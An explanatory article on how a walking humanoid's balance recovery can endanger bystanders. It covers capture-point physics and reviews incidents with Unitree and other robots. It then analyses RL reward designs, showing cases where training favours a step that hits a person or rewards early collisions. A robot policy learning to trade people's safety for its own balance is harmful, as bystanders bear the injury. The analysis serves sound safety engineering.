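# When a robot's self-stabilization conflicts with the safety of nearby people

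## Why a robot that balances may have to step toward people

A humanoid robot is built roughly like a person and intended for places where people already live and work. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) counted more than 160 models from over 120 companies. The average model is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. Those that walk on two legs stay upright only by moving, and the movement that prevents a fall can be a sudden step or a swing of an arm. Sometimes a person is in the way, as in several public incidents with robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. Here, "bystander" means any person near enough for the robot to strike, including its handler and the worker beside it.

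A robot's centre of mass is the average position of all its mass, near the hips in a standing humanoid. Its support area is the patch of floor inside a rubber band stretched around the parts of its feet that touch the ground. A motionless object stays up as long as its centre of mass is above its support area. A table meets that condition easily and without power. A humanoid has small feet, a high centre of mass and legs with joints that fold unless motors hold them. Engineers call such a robot dynamically stable, meaning that it stays upright only through continuous powered movement and falls when it loses power.

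When something goes wrong with an industrial arm on a fixed base, the arm brakes its joints and switches off, and a person can then walk up to it. Prather and Keller point out that locking every joint does not necessarily make a humanoid safe, because one has to assume that the locked pose is unstable. A robot that freezes in mid-stride is on one foot and may already be tipping. They describe a machine of over 60 kg slumping to the ground, where it could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person. An ISO working group is now drafting a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots of this kind.

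### The capture point

To work out where a robot must step, engineers use a reduced-order model, meaning a simple model that stands in for the whole machine. The usual choice is the linear inverted pendulum. All the mass sits in a single point at a constant height z, on top of a weightless leg that touches the floor at one spot. If x is the horizontal position of the mass and p is the position of the foot, the mass accelerates at

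ω²(x − p), where ω = √(g/z)

and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The farther the mass gets from the point above the foot, the faster it accelerates away.

Koolen (2011), in *Capturability-Based Analysis and Control of Legged Locomotion*, derives the right place for the foot from an energy argument. Suppose the mass is moving toward the foot at speed v. The quantity ½v² − ½ω²(x − p)² stays constant until the next step. If it is positive, the mass passes over the foot and speeds up on the far side. If it is negative, the mass turns back before it gets there. Only at exactly zero does the mass come to rest above the foot, and solving for p gives

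p = x + v/ω.

This is the capture point, the spot on the ground where the robot must place its foot to come to rest. The formula leaves out how long a step takes and how far a leg can reach, and these two limits create the problem for bystanders. Until the stepping foot lands, the distance from the standing foot to the capture point grows by a factor of e^(ωt) in time t.

For a robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, ω is about 3.3 per second. If the robot weighs 66 kg and is standing still with its centre of mass directly above its foot, knocking it forward at 0.8 m/s takes an impulse (force multiplied by duration) of about 53 newton-seconds. In *Booster Lab*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) delivered blows of up to roughly that size to a Booster T1 humanoid with a 10 kg ball released from a height of 1.3 m, and the robot did not fall.

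At the moment of the push the capture point is 0.8/3.3, or 0.24 m, ahead of the standing foot. Koolen puts the shortest time between steps for a human-like body at 0.3 s, based on experiments on people recovering from a trip. In that time the distance grows by a factor of about 2.7, to about 0.65 m. The free foot, starting beside the other one, has to average nearly 2.2 m/s to land on the capture point.

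Landing the foot earlier or later would not make the step gentler. An earlier landing shortens the distance but leaves less time to cover it, and a later landing does the reverse. The average speed the foot needs is (v/ω)·e^(ωt)/t, which is lowest when t = 1/ω. For this robot that is 0.30 s, almost exactly the time in the example, and the foot then needs e (about 2.72) times the speed of the push. So in this model the foot must average at least about 2.2 m/s to stop the robot in a single step. The landing also cannot come much later, because with a longest step of 0.7 m, again Koolen's human-like value, the capture point is out of reach 0.32 s after the push.

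A real foot makes these numbers less severe. By pressing down with its toes, a robot shifts the centre of pressure (the point where the floor's upward force acts) forward, and the capture point then moves away from the toes instead of from the ankle. If the toes are 0.2 m ahead of the ankle, the push of 0.8 m/s leaves the capture point only about 0.31 m ahead of the ankle after 0.3 s, so a modest step is enough. The push would have to be about 1.2 m/s for the capture point to reach 0.65 m in the same time. The foot extends much less behind the ankle and to the sides, so it helps less in those directions.

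Robots do use these gentler methods first. Poddar, McCrory and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery*, pushed a simulated Unitree H1-2 humanoid with increasing force. It absorbed 50 to 100 newtons with its ankles and 100 to 200 by bending at the hips. Between 200 and 300 newtons it took a step, and beyond that it braced with its hands. But Koolen estimates that in a human-like body, the length of the foot contributes only about 25% of the total ability to come to a stop, and lunging with the upper body only about 10%. Quick stepping supplies the rest. A step that takes 10% more time must cover 17% more distance to compensate.

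The pendulum is a crude model that leaves out slipping, changes in body height and forces from the swinging leg. It has still proved good enough to control real machines. Koolen and colleagues used it on M2V2, a pair of robot legs with twelve powered joints, which recovered from pushes of up to 21 newton-seconds while balancing on one leg. Recovering from a push past a certain size therefore requires a sudden step, whichever company wrote the robot's software.

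### When someone is standing there

Now put a bystander 0.65 m in front of the robot.

If the robot steps, its foot arrives at over 2 m/s and its body follows close behind. In the pendulum model, the centre of mass has by then moved 0.28 m forward and sped up from 0.8 to about 1.2 m/s. The step may also fail, because a person's shin can stop the foot short of the capture point, in which case the robot hits the person and still falls.

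If the robot does not step, it falls in the direction of the push, toward the bystander. Goswami, Yun and colleagues report in *Direction-Changing Fall Control of Humanoid Robots* that a full-sized humanoid takes 0.8 to 0.9 s to fall from standing after a mild push. An alert adult might get clear in that time, which is longer than the 0.3 s the step takes, but a small child or someone in a wheelchair might not. Anyone still in the way would be hit by the whole 66 kg robot rather than just its foot. A rule that forbids sudden steps near people would prevent injuries from the step but not from the fall.

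The remaining option is to step somewhere else. A robot that can take a second step does not have to hit the capture point exactly with its first. With the numbers above, the first step can miss by up to 0.26 m and a second one at full stretch will still stop the robot. However, the capture point always moves directly away from the new foot, so a foot that lands to the left of it sends the body to the right, and the second step has to follow. Whether this detour avoids the bystander depends on how much room there is on the other side. The robot can also stop trying to balance and use the time it has left to change the direction of its fall. A falling robot topples over one edge of its support area, as Goswami and colleagues observe, so a well-placed step can change which edge that is. Both manoeuvres require information about where the person is.

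Koolen's framework includes a "keep out region", a set of places the robot must not touch, which is somewhat like a bystander. The example is a pond that someone is crossing on stepping stones. Touching the water counts as a fallen state, just as the torso hitting the ground does. If we replace the pond with a person, stepping into them and falling over become equally bad failures, and the framework offers no way to choose between them when they are the only options. The analysis of where to step leaves out such regions and lists them as unexplored.

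Keeping a robot balanced is different from protecting its hardware. When protecting the hardware conflicts with human safety, people obviously come first, and some engineering researchers rank them this way. Goswami and colleagues, for example, separate limiting damage to the robot from limiting damage to others, and prioritize the second whenever a falling robot could hurt someone. Staying upright usually protects the people nearby as well as the machine, because the robot doesn't fall on them, but the effort to stay upright can also endanger them. Prather and Keller note that recoiling, or shifting parts of the body to compensate, could create new hazards even when it keeps the robot from falling. Balance and hardware can also conflict when no person is involved, since a violent recovery step may overload a knee that a soft, early fall would spare.

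### The software that takes the step

The control software of a walking robot usually has layers. At the top, a planner (or a person with a remote control) determines where the robot should go. Below it, a trained function called a locomotion policy turns sensor readings into leg movement commands many times a second. At the bottom, joint controllers turn those commands into motor torques. The joint controller Poddar and colleagues used works like a spring with a damper, pulling each joint toward its target angle and resisting fast motion. *QuietWalk* (2026), a project on walking with softer footfalls, has the same split, and its policy issues new joint targets 50 times a second.

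Developers now commonly train the policy by reinforcement learning in simulation. A simulated robot tries movements, a formula called the reward scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Chen and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated robots in parallel, in episodes of up to 20 seconds. At intervals they gave the robots a random horizontal jolt, so that the policy had to learn to recover from pushes. Such a policy learns the recovery step without anyone programming it in, because robots that take the step go on to collect more reward.

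The policy in *Booster Lab* receives its own recent commands, the angle and speed of each of 21 joints, the body's rotation, the direction of gravity and the target walking velocity. None of these inputs describes nearby people. The policy of Poddar and colleagues also senses only the robot's own body, and they leave perception of the surroundings to future work. At 50 commands a second, a policy issues 15 commands during the 0.3 s of the worked example. A planner with cameras may well have located the bystander, but if it updates once a second, the event will be over before its next update. Even a faster planner could send the *Booster Lab* policy only a walking velocity, because the policy has no input for a place where the foot must not land.

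Any controller for such a robot therefore ranks the person's safety, the robot's balance and its hardware against one another. A few designers write the ranking down, as a group at Caltech did with an ordered list of safety constraints. More often it is implicit in the weights of a reward function or in which control layers can override others. Even when the person comes first, the order of the other two can decide what happens to the person. If a controller caps the torque in a knee to protect the gearbox, and the recovery step needs more, the robot can fall on someone in front of it.

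## What happened when Unitree robots struck or alarmed people

Since February 2025, people have filmed humanoid robots lunging at spectators, thrashing beside engineers and kicking children. Unitree made most of the robots, and many headlines called the events attacks. Self-stabilization can explain only some of them. In every case below where a robot hit a child, the robot was performing a martial arts or dance routine.

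The table sorts the incidents by most likely cause. A balance reaction is a movement the control software makes to prevent a fall or get up after one. A scripted motion is a preprogrammed movement that runs regardless of who is nearby.

| Date | Incident | Harm to people | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | H1 lurches at a festival crowd | None | Balance reaction after a trip (unconfirmed) |
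| May 2025 | H1 thrashes while hanging from a stand | None | Balance reaction (unconfirmed) |
| July 2025 | Robot-fighting company's Unitree thrashes on a crane | None | Balance reaction (operator's account) |
| Feb 2026 | G1 falls and thrashes, China | Bleeding nose | Balance reaction (unconfirmed) |
| Nov 2025 | Robot kicks a girl, Xiangyang | Four teeth lost | Scripted motion |
| Dec 2025 | G1 copies its operator's kick | Kick to the groin | Copied motion |
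| Mar 2026 | Dancing robot hits a boy, China | Unclear | Probably scripted motion |
| June 2026 | G1 kicks a boy, Urumqi | Pain, no serious injury | Scripted motion |
| Sept 2026 | Robot kicks at an engineer, Zhejiang | None reported | Probably scripted motion |
| Jan 2026 | XPeng's Iron topples on stage, Shenzhen | None | Plain fall |
| Oct 2026 | Unitree H2-X fails a flip, Hangzhou | None reported | Plain fall |
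| Feb 2026 | Robot and elderly spectator collide, Chengdu | Bruising | Unknown |
| Apr 2026 | Dancing robot hugs a student, Xi'an | None | Unknown |
| Aug 2026 | Several humanoids crash or thrash, Beijing | None reported | Unknown |

Neither Unitree nor anyone else appears to have published sensor logs from any of these events, so the last column is based on video, statements by the people involved, and how such robots work.

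### The festival crowd

On 9 February 2025, a Unitree H1 robot, 180 cm tall and weighing 47 kg, walked up to a crowd barrier at a Spring Festival event. A visitor reached out a hand. The robot staggered, its head shot forward, and staff pulled it back. The Asia Business Daily's *When Reaching Out to the Robot, It Suddenly Snaps Its Head Forward* and several other outlets placed the event in Tianjin. Carl Strathearn and Emilia Sobolewska, two robotics researchers writing in ScienceAlert, placed it in Taishan, in the southern province of Guangdong. Nobody has resolved this disagreement, which suggests that the story received little checking.

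Unitree called the event "an accident". The rest of its statement is available only second-hand. The Asia Business Daily gave the cause as "program settings or sensor errors". Oddity Central's *Humanoid Robot Appears to Attack Crowd at Popular Chinese Festival* gave the likely cause as a software setting or a malfunctioning sensor, and said the company had already taken precautions against a repeat. Daily Mail's *Chilling moment humanoid robot 'attacks' crowd at Chinese festival* (2025) attributed a similar message to the festival's organisers, who reportedly called it a "simple robot failure" and said the robot had passed earlier safety tests. A wrong setting and a faulty sensor are different faults, so Unitree had not publicly settled on a cause.

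Some viewers thought the robot had simply tripped. BroBible's *Humanoid Robot Goes Full ‘Come At Me, Bro’ On A Festival Attendee* repeats a suggestion from Reddit that it caught on the fence and its upper body pitched forward. This is plausible under the pendulum model. If a robot walking at 1 m/s catches its foot just as its body passes over it, the capture point is about 0.30 m ahead. By the time a new step could land, 0.3 s later, the distance has grown to about 0.8 m, more than the longest step of 0.7 m. A fence in front of the shins would block the step anyway. The torso would then tip over the top of the fence, which would look like a headbutt to someone on the other side.

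A faulty orientation sensor could produce much the same video. If the sensor reports a forward lean that isn't there, the policy will send the robot forward to catch itself. The operator could also cause the lunge, since Strathearn and Sobolewska point out that a person controls the H1 with a handheld joystick. In my reading of the accounts, the stagger before the lunge makes a trip only somewhat more likely.

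If the robot did trip, the barrier's placement was part of the problem. A 1.8 m robot that can walk up to a fence can also fall over it, so the fence would have to stand at least 1.8 m from the robot to keep a fall away from the crowd.

### The robots on ropes

A second video, which TechSpot noted was undated, spread in May 2025. It showed two workers beside a robot resembling an H1. According to heise's *Malfunction*, the robot was hanging from a frame, a common way to test a humanoid without letting it fall, when it suddenly began to flail. The workers dodged the blows, and one grabbed the frame, which had slipped, and switched the robot off.

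The popular explanation is that the rope set off the flailing. Suppose a robot hangs by its head with its feet just brushing the floor and its balance policy running. The rope pulls a little to one side, so the torso leans. The orientation sensor measures the lean correctly, but the policy has no input for the rope. On a free-standing robot, the same readings would mean that a fall had begun. The policy therefore commands the movements that stopped such falls in training, perhaps a push with the ankle, then a step and a swing of the arms.

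On the ground, the step would put a foot under the body, which would reduce the lean and make the next commands gentler. On the rope, the foot carries almost no weight and slides while the rope holds the head in place, so the robot keeps leaning and the commands to correct the lean continue.

This explains why a correction would continue, but not why it would grow. A policy without memory outputs the same commands whenever it gets the same readings, so the robot would just hold an odd pose with one leg out. Some controllers, however, add up error over time, so a two-second lean produces a larger correction than a one-second lean. A learned policy that receives its own recent commands as input might do something similar.

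The robot's own momentum could also make its movements grow. When a hanging body swings a leg forward, its torso rotates the other way, so each correction creates a new lean. If every lean is 20% larger than the last, a lean of 2 degrees grows to about 12 degrees after ten swings. The growth stops when the motors reach their limits or somebody cuts the power.

This explanation is physically sound, but there is little evidence that it describes what happened in May 2025. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* traced the idea to a YouTube channel called Chris Wabs, and Unitree had not replied to the outlet's questions. The Western Journal's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Humans After Terrifying Error* took its version, in which the robot's corrections kept growing, from an Instagram account. *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), an entry in an OECD incident database,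 attributes the incident to a fault in the "auto-correction system", but an AI wrote the summary and it names nobody who examined the robot. Press claims that investigators reached this conclusion deserve no weight unless they name the investigators. heise thought a coding error was more likely, and New Atlas also considered the possibility that the engineers had started a program that did not run as expected.

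A similar episode two months later provides better evidence. REK, a company that stages robot fights, hung a Unitree robot from a crane and started its software. The robot thrashed until the whole apparatus crashed down, narrowly missing the technicians. *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025) quotes the cause given by Cix Liv of REK: "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground".

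Running a walking policy in mid-air can cause trouble even when the robot isn't leaning. The joint controllers act like springs, so the policy presses against the floor by commanding an angle beyond the one the floor lets the joint reach. At an illustrative stiffness of 200 newton-metres per radian, a torque of 60 newton-metres requires an offset of 0.3 radians, or 17 degrees. Without the floor, the joint swings through those 17 degrees. The policy then receives readings unlike any from its training, and its next commands may be worse.

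Of the operators in the balance cases, only Liv has given a technical cause, blaming REK rather than the manufacturer. But Liv had asked viewers to make the clip go viral to pay for repairs, and Ngo notes that nobody had independently verified it. The robot's model is also uncertain, because Fox News called it an H1 in its text and a G1 in a caption.

Robots hang from ropes every day without thrashing, so a rope can only cause it when the balance software is also running. The shutdown procedure in MyBotShop's distributor guide, *Unitree H1 · Humanoid*, is to put the robot into damping, a mode in which the joints only resist motion, before reattaching the rope. The guide gives no reason for this order, but the order fits Liv's account.

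### The fall that bloodied a man's nose

In a video that Eren Chen posted on X on 18 February 2026, a G1, Unitree's smaller humanoid, loses its balance while performing for a crowd in China. A man who seems to be its operator grabs at it to stop it falling. The robot hits the ground with its limbs thrashing and strikes him in the nose, and he squats on the ground, bleeding. Landymore, in *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose*, also reports Chen's explanation that Unitree trains the robot "to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall".

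Eren Chen claims to work for Booster Robotics, a competitor, and cites no data from the robot. Landymore found some support for Chen's explanation in other videos, in which G1s that fall over often thrash. The thrashing could come from a policy trained to get up, as Chen suggests, or from a walking policy that kept running while the robot was lying down, much as REK's kept running while its robot was in the air. The man's grip may have added to the disturbance, since the software could not account for his hands, just as it could not account for a rope.

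On either explanation, this is the clearest case of someone being injured by software meant to get a robot upright or keep it there. The injury was also easier to avoid than one caused by a sudden step to keep balance. A standing robot may fall on a bystander if its leg motors are switched off, but this one was already on the ground, so switching them off would not have harmed the man.

### Kicks and dances that ignored the audience

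The worst injury happened on 12 November 2025 at the science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province. A robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face while a kindergarten group stood around it. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. The most detailed account is *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), from 紫牛新闻, a Chinese newspaper's news service. The girl's mother, who had watched the museum's security footage, said that the robot approached under an operator's control, took two steps forward, raised its leg and spun, and that her daughter had not moved.

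A museum official told the reporters that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly during what was meant to be a rehearsal. The operator's employer, which runs the museum's exhibits, confirmed to the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊 that the robot was a Unitree (*5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应*, 2026). Nothing in these accounts suggests that the robot lost its balance. Yet the AI-written summary in OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) attributes the injury to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior", which is another reason not to rely on the database's entry for the May 2025 video.

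The family repeatedly asked for the operator's qualifications, the training records, the robot's run logs and any investigation report, but had received none by late August 2026. The two sides settled days later, according to 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026), and the museum was still holding regular robot shows.

At a Children's Day show in June 2026, a G1 in a clown wig did a spinning kick and hit a boy in the stomach. He doubled over but had no serious injury. Da Costa, in *Robot Kicks Child In Stomach During Demo In China*, identifies the location as the Urumqi Botanical Garden. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, cites unnamed engineers who said the robot was working "as intended". Their claim is believable because a spinning kick is a standard part of these shows. 中国新闻周刊 reported that there was no solid barrier and that many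 children were watching from close up.

Less is known about the dancing robot that hit a boy in March 2026. Complex reported that it was probably a G1 weighing about 35 kg. Dances are scripted, but that does not explain why the robot was close enough to hit him. It may have drifted, or the operator may have started it in the wrong place.

*Elon Musk laughs as rival Chinese humanoid robot kicks its teleoperator* (Lam, 2025) describes a December 2025 incident in which a G1 was copying the movements of an engineer in a motion-capture suit. The engineer kicked while he and the robot faced the same way, and the robot copied the kick as commanded, hitting him in the groin.

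Reports give conflicting accounts of the September 2026 video. In La7's *Robot umanoide Unitree fuori controllo, calci volanti sfiorano l'ingegnere*, an engineer in Shaoxing starts a program, and a Unitree robot turns and kicks, just missing him. Filankembo (2026), in *Un robot devient fou et se déchaîne (encore) sur un humain*, also names Unitree and places the event in a robotics laboratory in Zhejiang, the province that includes Shaoxing. But ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) attributes the robot to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the incident to a malfunction. An Israeli report by רוזן (2026), *קונג פו פרוע*, adds that the robot bowed to the camera after a spinning kick. This detail is more telling, because a bow fits the end of a martial arts routine but would not help a robot avoid falling.

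Balance still matters in these cases because it limits what an operator can do once a kick has begun. A robot stands on one foot during a spinning kick. According to MyBotShop's guide, the emergency stop makes an H1 relax and sink to the ground, so users must keep the area clear. Pressing it halfway through a kick could drop the robot onto the child it was about to hit, so the safe time to intervene is before the kick starts. A manager at one amusement park told 中国新闻周刊 that his staff clear people away before any large movement. He added that the industry has no common standard and that such precautions depend on each operator's goodwill.

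### Plain falls and unexplained collisions

The Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding* reported that XPeng's Iron toppled forward at its first public demonstration, in Shenzhen on 31 January 2026, and that staff had to carry it away. In October, Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip in Hangzhou. Unitree did not answer questions from Global Times, according to the newspaper's *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). Neither fall hurt anyone, as far as the reports show, but a spectator within reach of either robot would have been in danger from the fall alone, without any sudden recovery step.

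The collision in Chengdu on 3 February 2026 is harder to classify. The Asia Business Daily cited witnesses who said that an elderly spectator tried to avoid an approaching robot and ran into it, and both fell. 中国新闻周刊 reported that the robot left its planned path and knocked the person down. These accounts are consistent with a navigation error, an operator's mistake or a series of balancing steps. Nobody has disclosed the robot's manufacturer.

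In April, a robot in Xi'an hugged a student in the middle of a dance. OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026), another AI-written summary, attributes this to interference from drone signals. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026), also written by AI, lists robots that hit barriers, broke at the waist or thrashed during preparations for two events in August. It gives no cause beyond "technical failures".

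The growing number of incidents does not show that the robots are becoming more dangerous. 中国新闻周刊 cites an estimate that China's robot rental market will grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026, which means that many more people now stand near these machines. Dramatic incidents are also more likely to be shared on video. A robot that steps on a handler's foot while catching its balance is unlikely to go viral, although it would illustrate the problem better than most of the kicks.

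### What a log would settle

A useful log would record, for every control cycle, the torso's orientation and rotation, each joint's angle, speed and torque, the load on each foot and the commands sent to the motors. It would also record which program was running and what the operator pressed. At 100 numbers per cycle and 50 cycles a second, one minute of logging would produce 300,000 numbers, which take up less space than a typical phone photo.

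If a kick was scripted, the commands would follow the stored routine from the moment the operator started it, whereas in a balance reaction they would change in response to a lean or a jolt. If a sensor was faulty, the log would show a lean that the video does not. For the festival robot, one foot stopping suddenly just before the lunge would suggest that the fence caused it, and a push on the joystick would suggest that the operator did.

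Anyone with both the log and the policy could also feed the recorded readings back into the policy. If it produces the same commands as in the log, the software behaved as trained, and the fix is to change the training or when people switch the policy on. If it produces different commands, some other program or fault was moving the robot.

The rope explanation is also easy to test without the original log. Engineers could hang an H1 behind a barrier with a force gauge in the rope, run the balance policy and gradually lift the robot until its feet carry no weight. If the explanation is right, the thrashing should begin as the feet lose their grip and stop when the engineers switch to damping.

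## What a walking robot's training reward says about falls and people

Unitree publishes code for training its G1 robot to walk, including the rewards used in training. *Parameter Tuning Guide*, an independent user's walk-through of that code, lists the reward weights. The robots Unitree sells may run a different policy, but the public code follows the usual method for training humanoids.

### The G1's reward

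Training takes place in Isaac Lab, a robot simulator from the chipmaker Nvidia. It runs 4,096 copies of the G1 at once, according to *RL Training Guide*, by the same user. Each copy has to follow a randomly chosen walking velocity, and the policy collects reward in every control cycle, 50 times a second. These are the terms that matter most here:

| Term | Weight | Mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Following the commanded velocity | +1.0 | Task |
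| Following the commanded turning rate | +0.5 | Task |
| Staying "alive" (not having fallen) | +0.15 | Balance |
| Tilting | −5.0 | Balance |
| Joints close to their limits | −5.0 | Hardware |
| Contact on body parts other than the feet | −1.0 | Balance and hardware |
| Abrupt changes in commands | −0.05 | Smoothness |
| Joint speed | −0.001 | Smoothness |
| Energy use | −0.00002 | Efficiency |

The weights are not directly comparable because each multiplies a different quantity. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* shows that the tilt penalty's weight multiplies the squared sine of the lean angle. A 10-degree lean incurs a penalty of 0.15 per cycle, which cancels the bonus for staying alive.

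Every 5 seconds the simulator pushes each robot by changing its velocity by up to 0.5 m/s. An episode ends after 20 seconds or when the robot falls, which the code defines as the torso dropping below 0.2 m or tilting by more than 0.8 radians (46 degrees). The robot therefore gets no training in what to do beyond 46 degrees, which could help explain why G1s often thrash when they fall.

After a fall the robot earns nothing more in that episode. To work out how much this costs, the learning algorithm discounts later rewards, multiplying them by 0.99 for each cycle of delay. A steady reward of 1 per cycle is then worth

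1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

The bonus for staying alive is worth only 15 by this measure. But a robot that follows its commands perfectly also receives 1.5 per cycle for doing so, worth another 150, and it loses that reward too if it falls. Most of the incentive to stay upright therefore comes from the ordinary rewards for walking.

Isaac Lab's own walking tasks add an explicit penalty of 200 for a fall. The penalty appears in the H1 reward file reproduced in Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정*. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), a paper on learning algorithms for legged robots, uses it for both the H1 and the G1, and *Fast World Planner* (2026) uses it to train a G1 in another simulator, mjlab. According to mjlab's documentation page *task layer*, the software multiplies every reward term by the length of a cycle, so the 200 becomes 4 when a cycle lasts 0.02 s. All the terms shrink by the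 same factor, so their ranking doesn't change.

The reward penalizes strain on the hardware far less than falling. *Bridging the Gap* subtracts 0.00000015 times the square of the G1's knee torque each cycle. Running one knee at 100 newton-metres through a 0.3-second recovery therefore subtracts about 0.02, whereas a fall loses the robot up to 500 (the penalty of 200 plus 300 in lost rewards). The effort increases the expected reward if it lowers the chance of falling by even one in 20,000.

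The reward gives people no rank. The simulated world contains only a robot and flat ground. Each cycle produces 96 numbers, of the same kinds as the inputs of the *Booster Lab* policy. The policy receives the five most recent sets, 480 numbers in all, and none of them comes from a camera or lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). *Bridging the Gap* adds 187 measurements of the ground's height around the robot, but a person lying on the floor would give much the same readings as a low ledge. Isaac Lab's library of common reward functions has no term that refers to a person.

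Adding simulated people would not be enough to change this. The penalty for unwanted contact depends on how many body parts are under more than a set force, whatever they are touching. The robot would get the same penalty for hitting someone in the face with its hand as for touching the floor with its knee, and no penalty for a kick, because the feet are exempt. *Agile But Safe* (2024), a paper on fast legged robots, also penalises sideways collisions of the feet, which would cover kicks. In the remote-controlled walking tasks of *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), another public training package, only the feet can collide with anything, so an arm would pass through a simulated person.

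### Putting a price on hitting someone

Suppose a designer adds simulated people and charges 10 for hitting one. Take a robot that earns 1 per cycle, so that staying up is worth 100. Someone pushes it, and the only recovery step available is certain to hit a bystander. If the robot falls with probability p without the step and q with it, the expected values are

- with the step: 100(1 − q) − 10
- without it: 100(1 − p).

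The step scores higher when p − q exceeds 0.10. Training therefore favours a step that is certain to hit someone if it cuts the chance of falling by more than 10 percentage points. In general, the threshold is C/L, where C is the penalty for a hit and L is the reward lost in a fall.

Here is the threshold for several setups with the same penalty of 10. The figures are for a robot that follows its commands perfectly, and they leave out the smaller reward terms.

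| Setup | Loss from a fall | Cut in fall risk that justifies a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cycle, discount 0.99 | 100 | 10 points |
| Unitree's G1 code | 165 | 6 points |
| H1 in *Bridging the Gap* | 400 | 2.5 points |
| G1 in *Bridging the Gap* | 500 | 2 points |
| The same G1, discount 0.97 | 300 | 3.3 points |

The last two rows come from the same paper, which uses a discount of 0.99 with one learning algorithm and 0.97 with the other. An engineer who switches algorithms can therefore affect how the robot weighs a person's safety against its own balance without changing the reward.

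A penalty of 10 is large compared with those in published rewards, although those apply to collisions in general, not specifically to collisions with people. *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025) penalizes ending an episode in failure by 500 and a collision on a protected body part by 1 per cycle.

### Raising the price

The obvious remedy is to increase the penalty for hitting a person. A step can cut the chance of falling by at most 100 percentage points, so if the penalty exceeds the reward lost in a fall, a step that is certain to hit someone always lowers the expected reward. In the example, any penalty above 100 is enough.

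But this penalty covers only the step. If it also applies when the robot falls on someone, stepping can again score higher than falling. For example, when the fall is certain to hit the same person, both options incur C, but the fall also loses L. Stepping may be the right choice in that case, since a robot's foot usually does less damage than its whole body.

In Unitree's setup, however, the episode would often end too early to penalize the fall. By the time a rigid robot 1.3 m tall has tilted 46 degrees, its head has moved about 0.93 m forward. It would hit someone standing 1 m away only after the episode was over, so it would receive no penalty. A large penalty would then teach the robot to avoid stepping into that person but not to avoid falling on them. To penalize both, the simulation has to continue until the robot is lying still.

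A high penalty for collisions can also stop a robot from learning to walk near people. Suppose walking earns 1 more per cycle than standing still, for a total of 100, and a half-trained robot has a 10% chance of bumping into someone. A penalty of 10 lowers the expected reward for walking by 1, so the robot keeps walking. A penalty of 10,000 lowers it by 1,000, which outweighs the 100 gained, so the robot stands still and never practises walking around people. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy*, argue that collision penalties are hard to tune and can produce behaviour that is too cautious or still unsafe.

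A designer can start with a low penalty and raise it as the robot improves. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) automates something similar by adapting the penalty weights during training. But the total reward is still a weighted sum, and the paper notes that ordinary reinforcement learning cannot guarantee that a robot won't fall during or after training.

Some software limits the effect of large penalties. *MuJoCo Playground* keeps the total reward in each cycle from falling below zero, so a collision penalty can at most cancel the reward the robot would otherwise have received in that cycle. Raising the penalty from 10 to 10,000 would make no difference.

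A large penalty may not put safety strictly first. *Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot that follows a person. Per cycle, it earns up to 50 for staying close to the person and loses 200 for coming too near an obstacle, which according to the paper "strictly prioritizes safety". But a policy can earn more total reward by spending one cycle too near an obstacle if doing so gains it five extra cycles of following, worth up to 250.

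### Ending the episode on contact

Another remedy is to end the episode when the robot touches a person, so that it loses all later rewards. *環境設定パラメータ(velocity_env_cfg.py)*, a Japanese guide to Unitree's code for four-legged robots, shows that the code already ends an episode when the contact force on the torso exceeds 1 newton.

A hit is then as bad for the reward as a fall, so training never favours a step that is certain to hit someone over a real chance of staying up without it. If the robot is going to fall anyway, training favours whichever ending comes later. Suppose the stepping foot would reach the person after 0.3 s, and a fall would pass the tilt limit after 0.6 s. At a reward of 1 per cycle, the robot collects about 14 before the hit and about 26 before the fall, so training favours the fall, even if the robot lands on the same person. Adding the same penalty of 200 to both endings,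 as *Fast World Planner* does for a low torso and for hard contact with the ground, strengthens that preference, because discounting shrinks the later penalty more.

Ending the episode when the robot hits someone can also backfire if the rewards are negative. Early in training, a clumsy robot may lose more to penalties than it earns. At −1 per cycle, ending the episode avoids a loss of 100, so training would encourage the robot to hit someone. *MuJoCo Playground* prevents this by clipping each cycle's reward so that it can't fall below zero.

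Ending a training episode whenever a robot breaks a rule can make learning impossible if there are many rules. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained the four-legged robot Solo-12 with more than 60 limits, including limits on joint torque, foot force and collisions. When any violation ended the episode, the robot earned no reward because it could not explore far enough to learn how to avoid violations.

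Their alternative, Constraints as Terminations, gives each violation only a chance of ending the episode:

δ = the largest, over all limits i, of pᵢ × min(cᵢ/cᵢᵐᵃˣ, 1).

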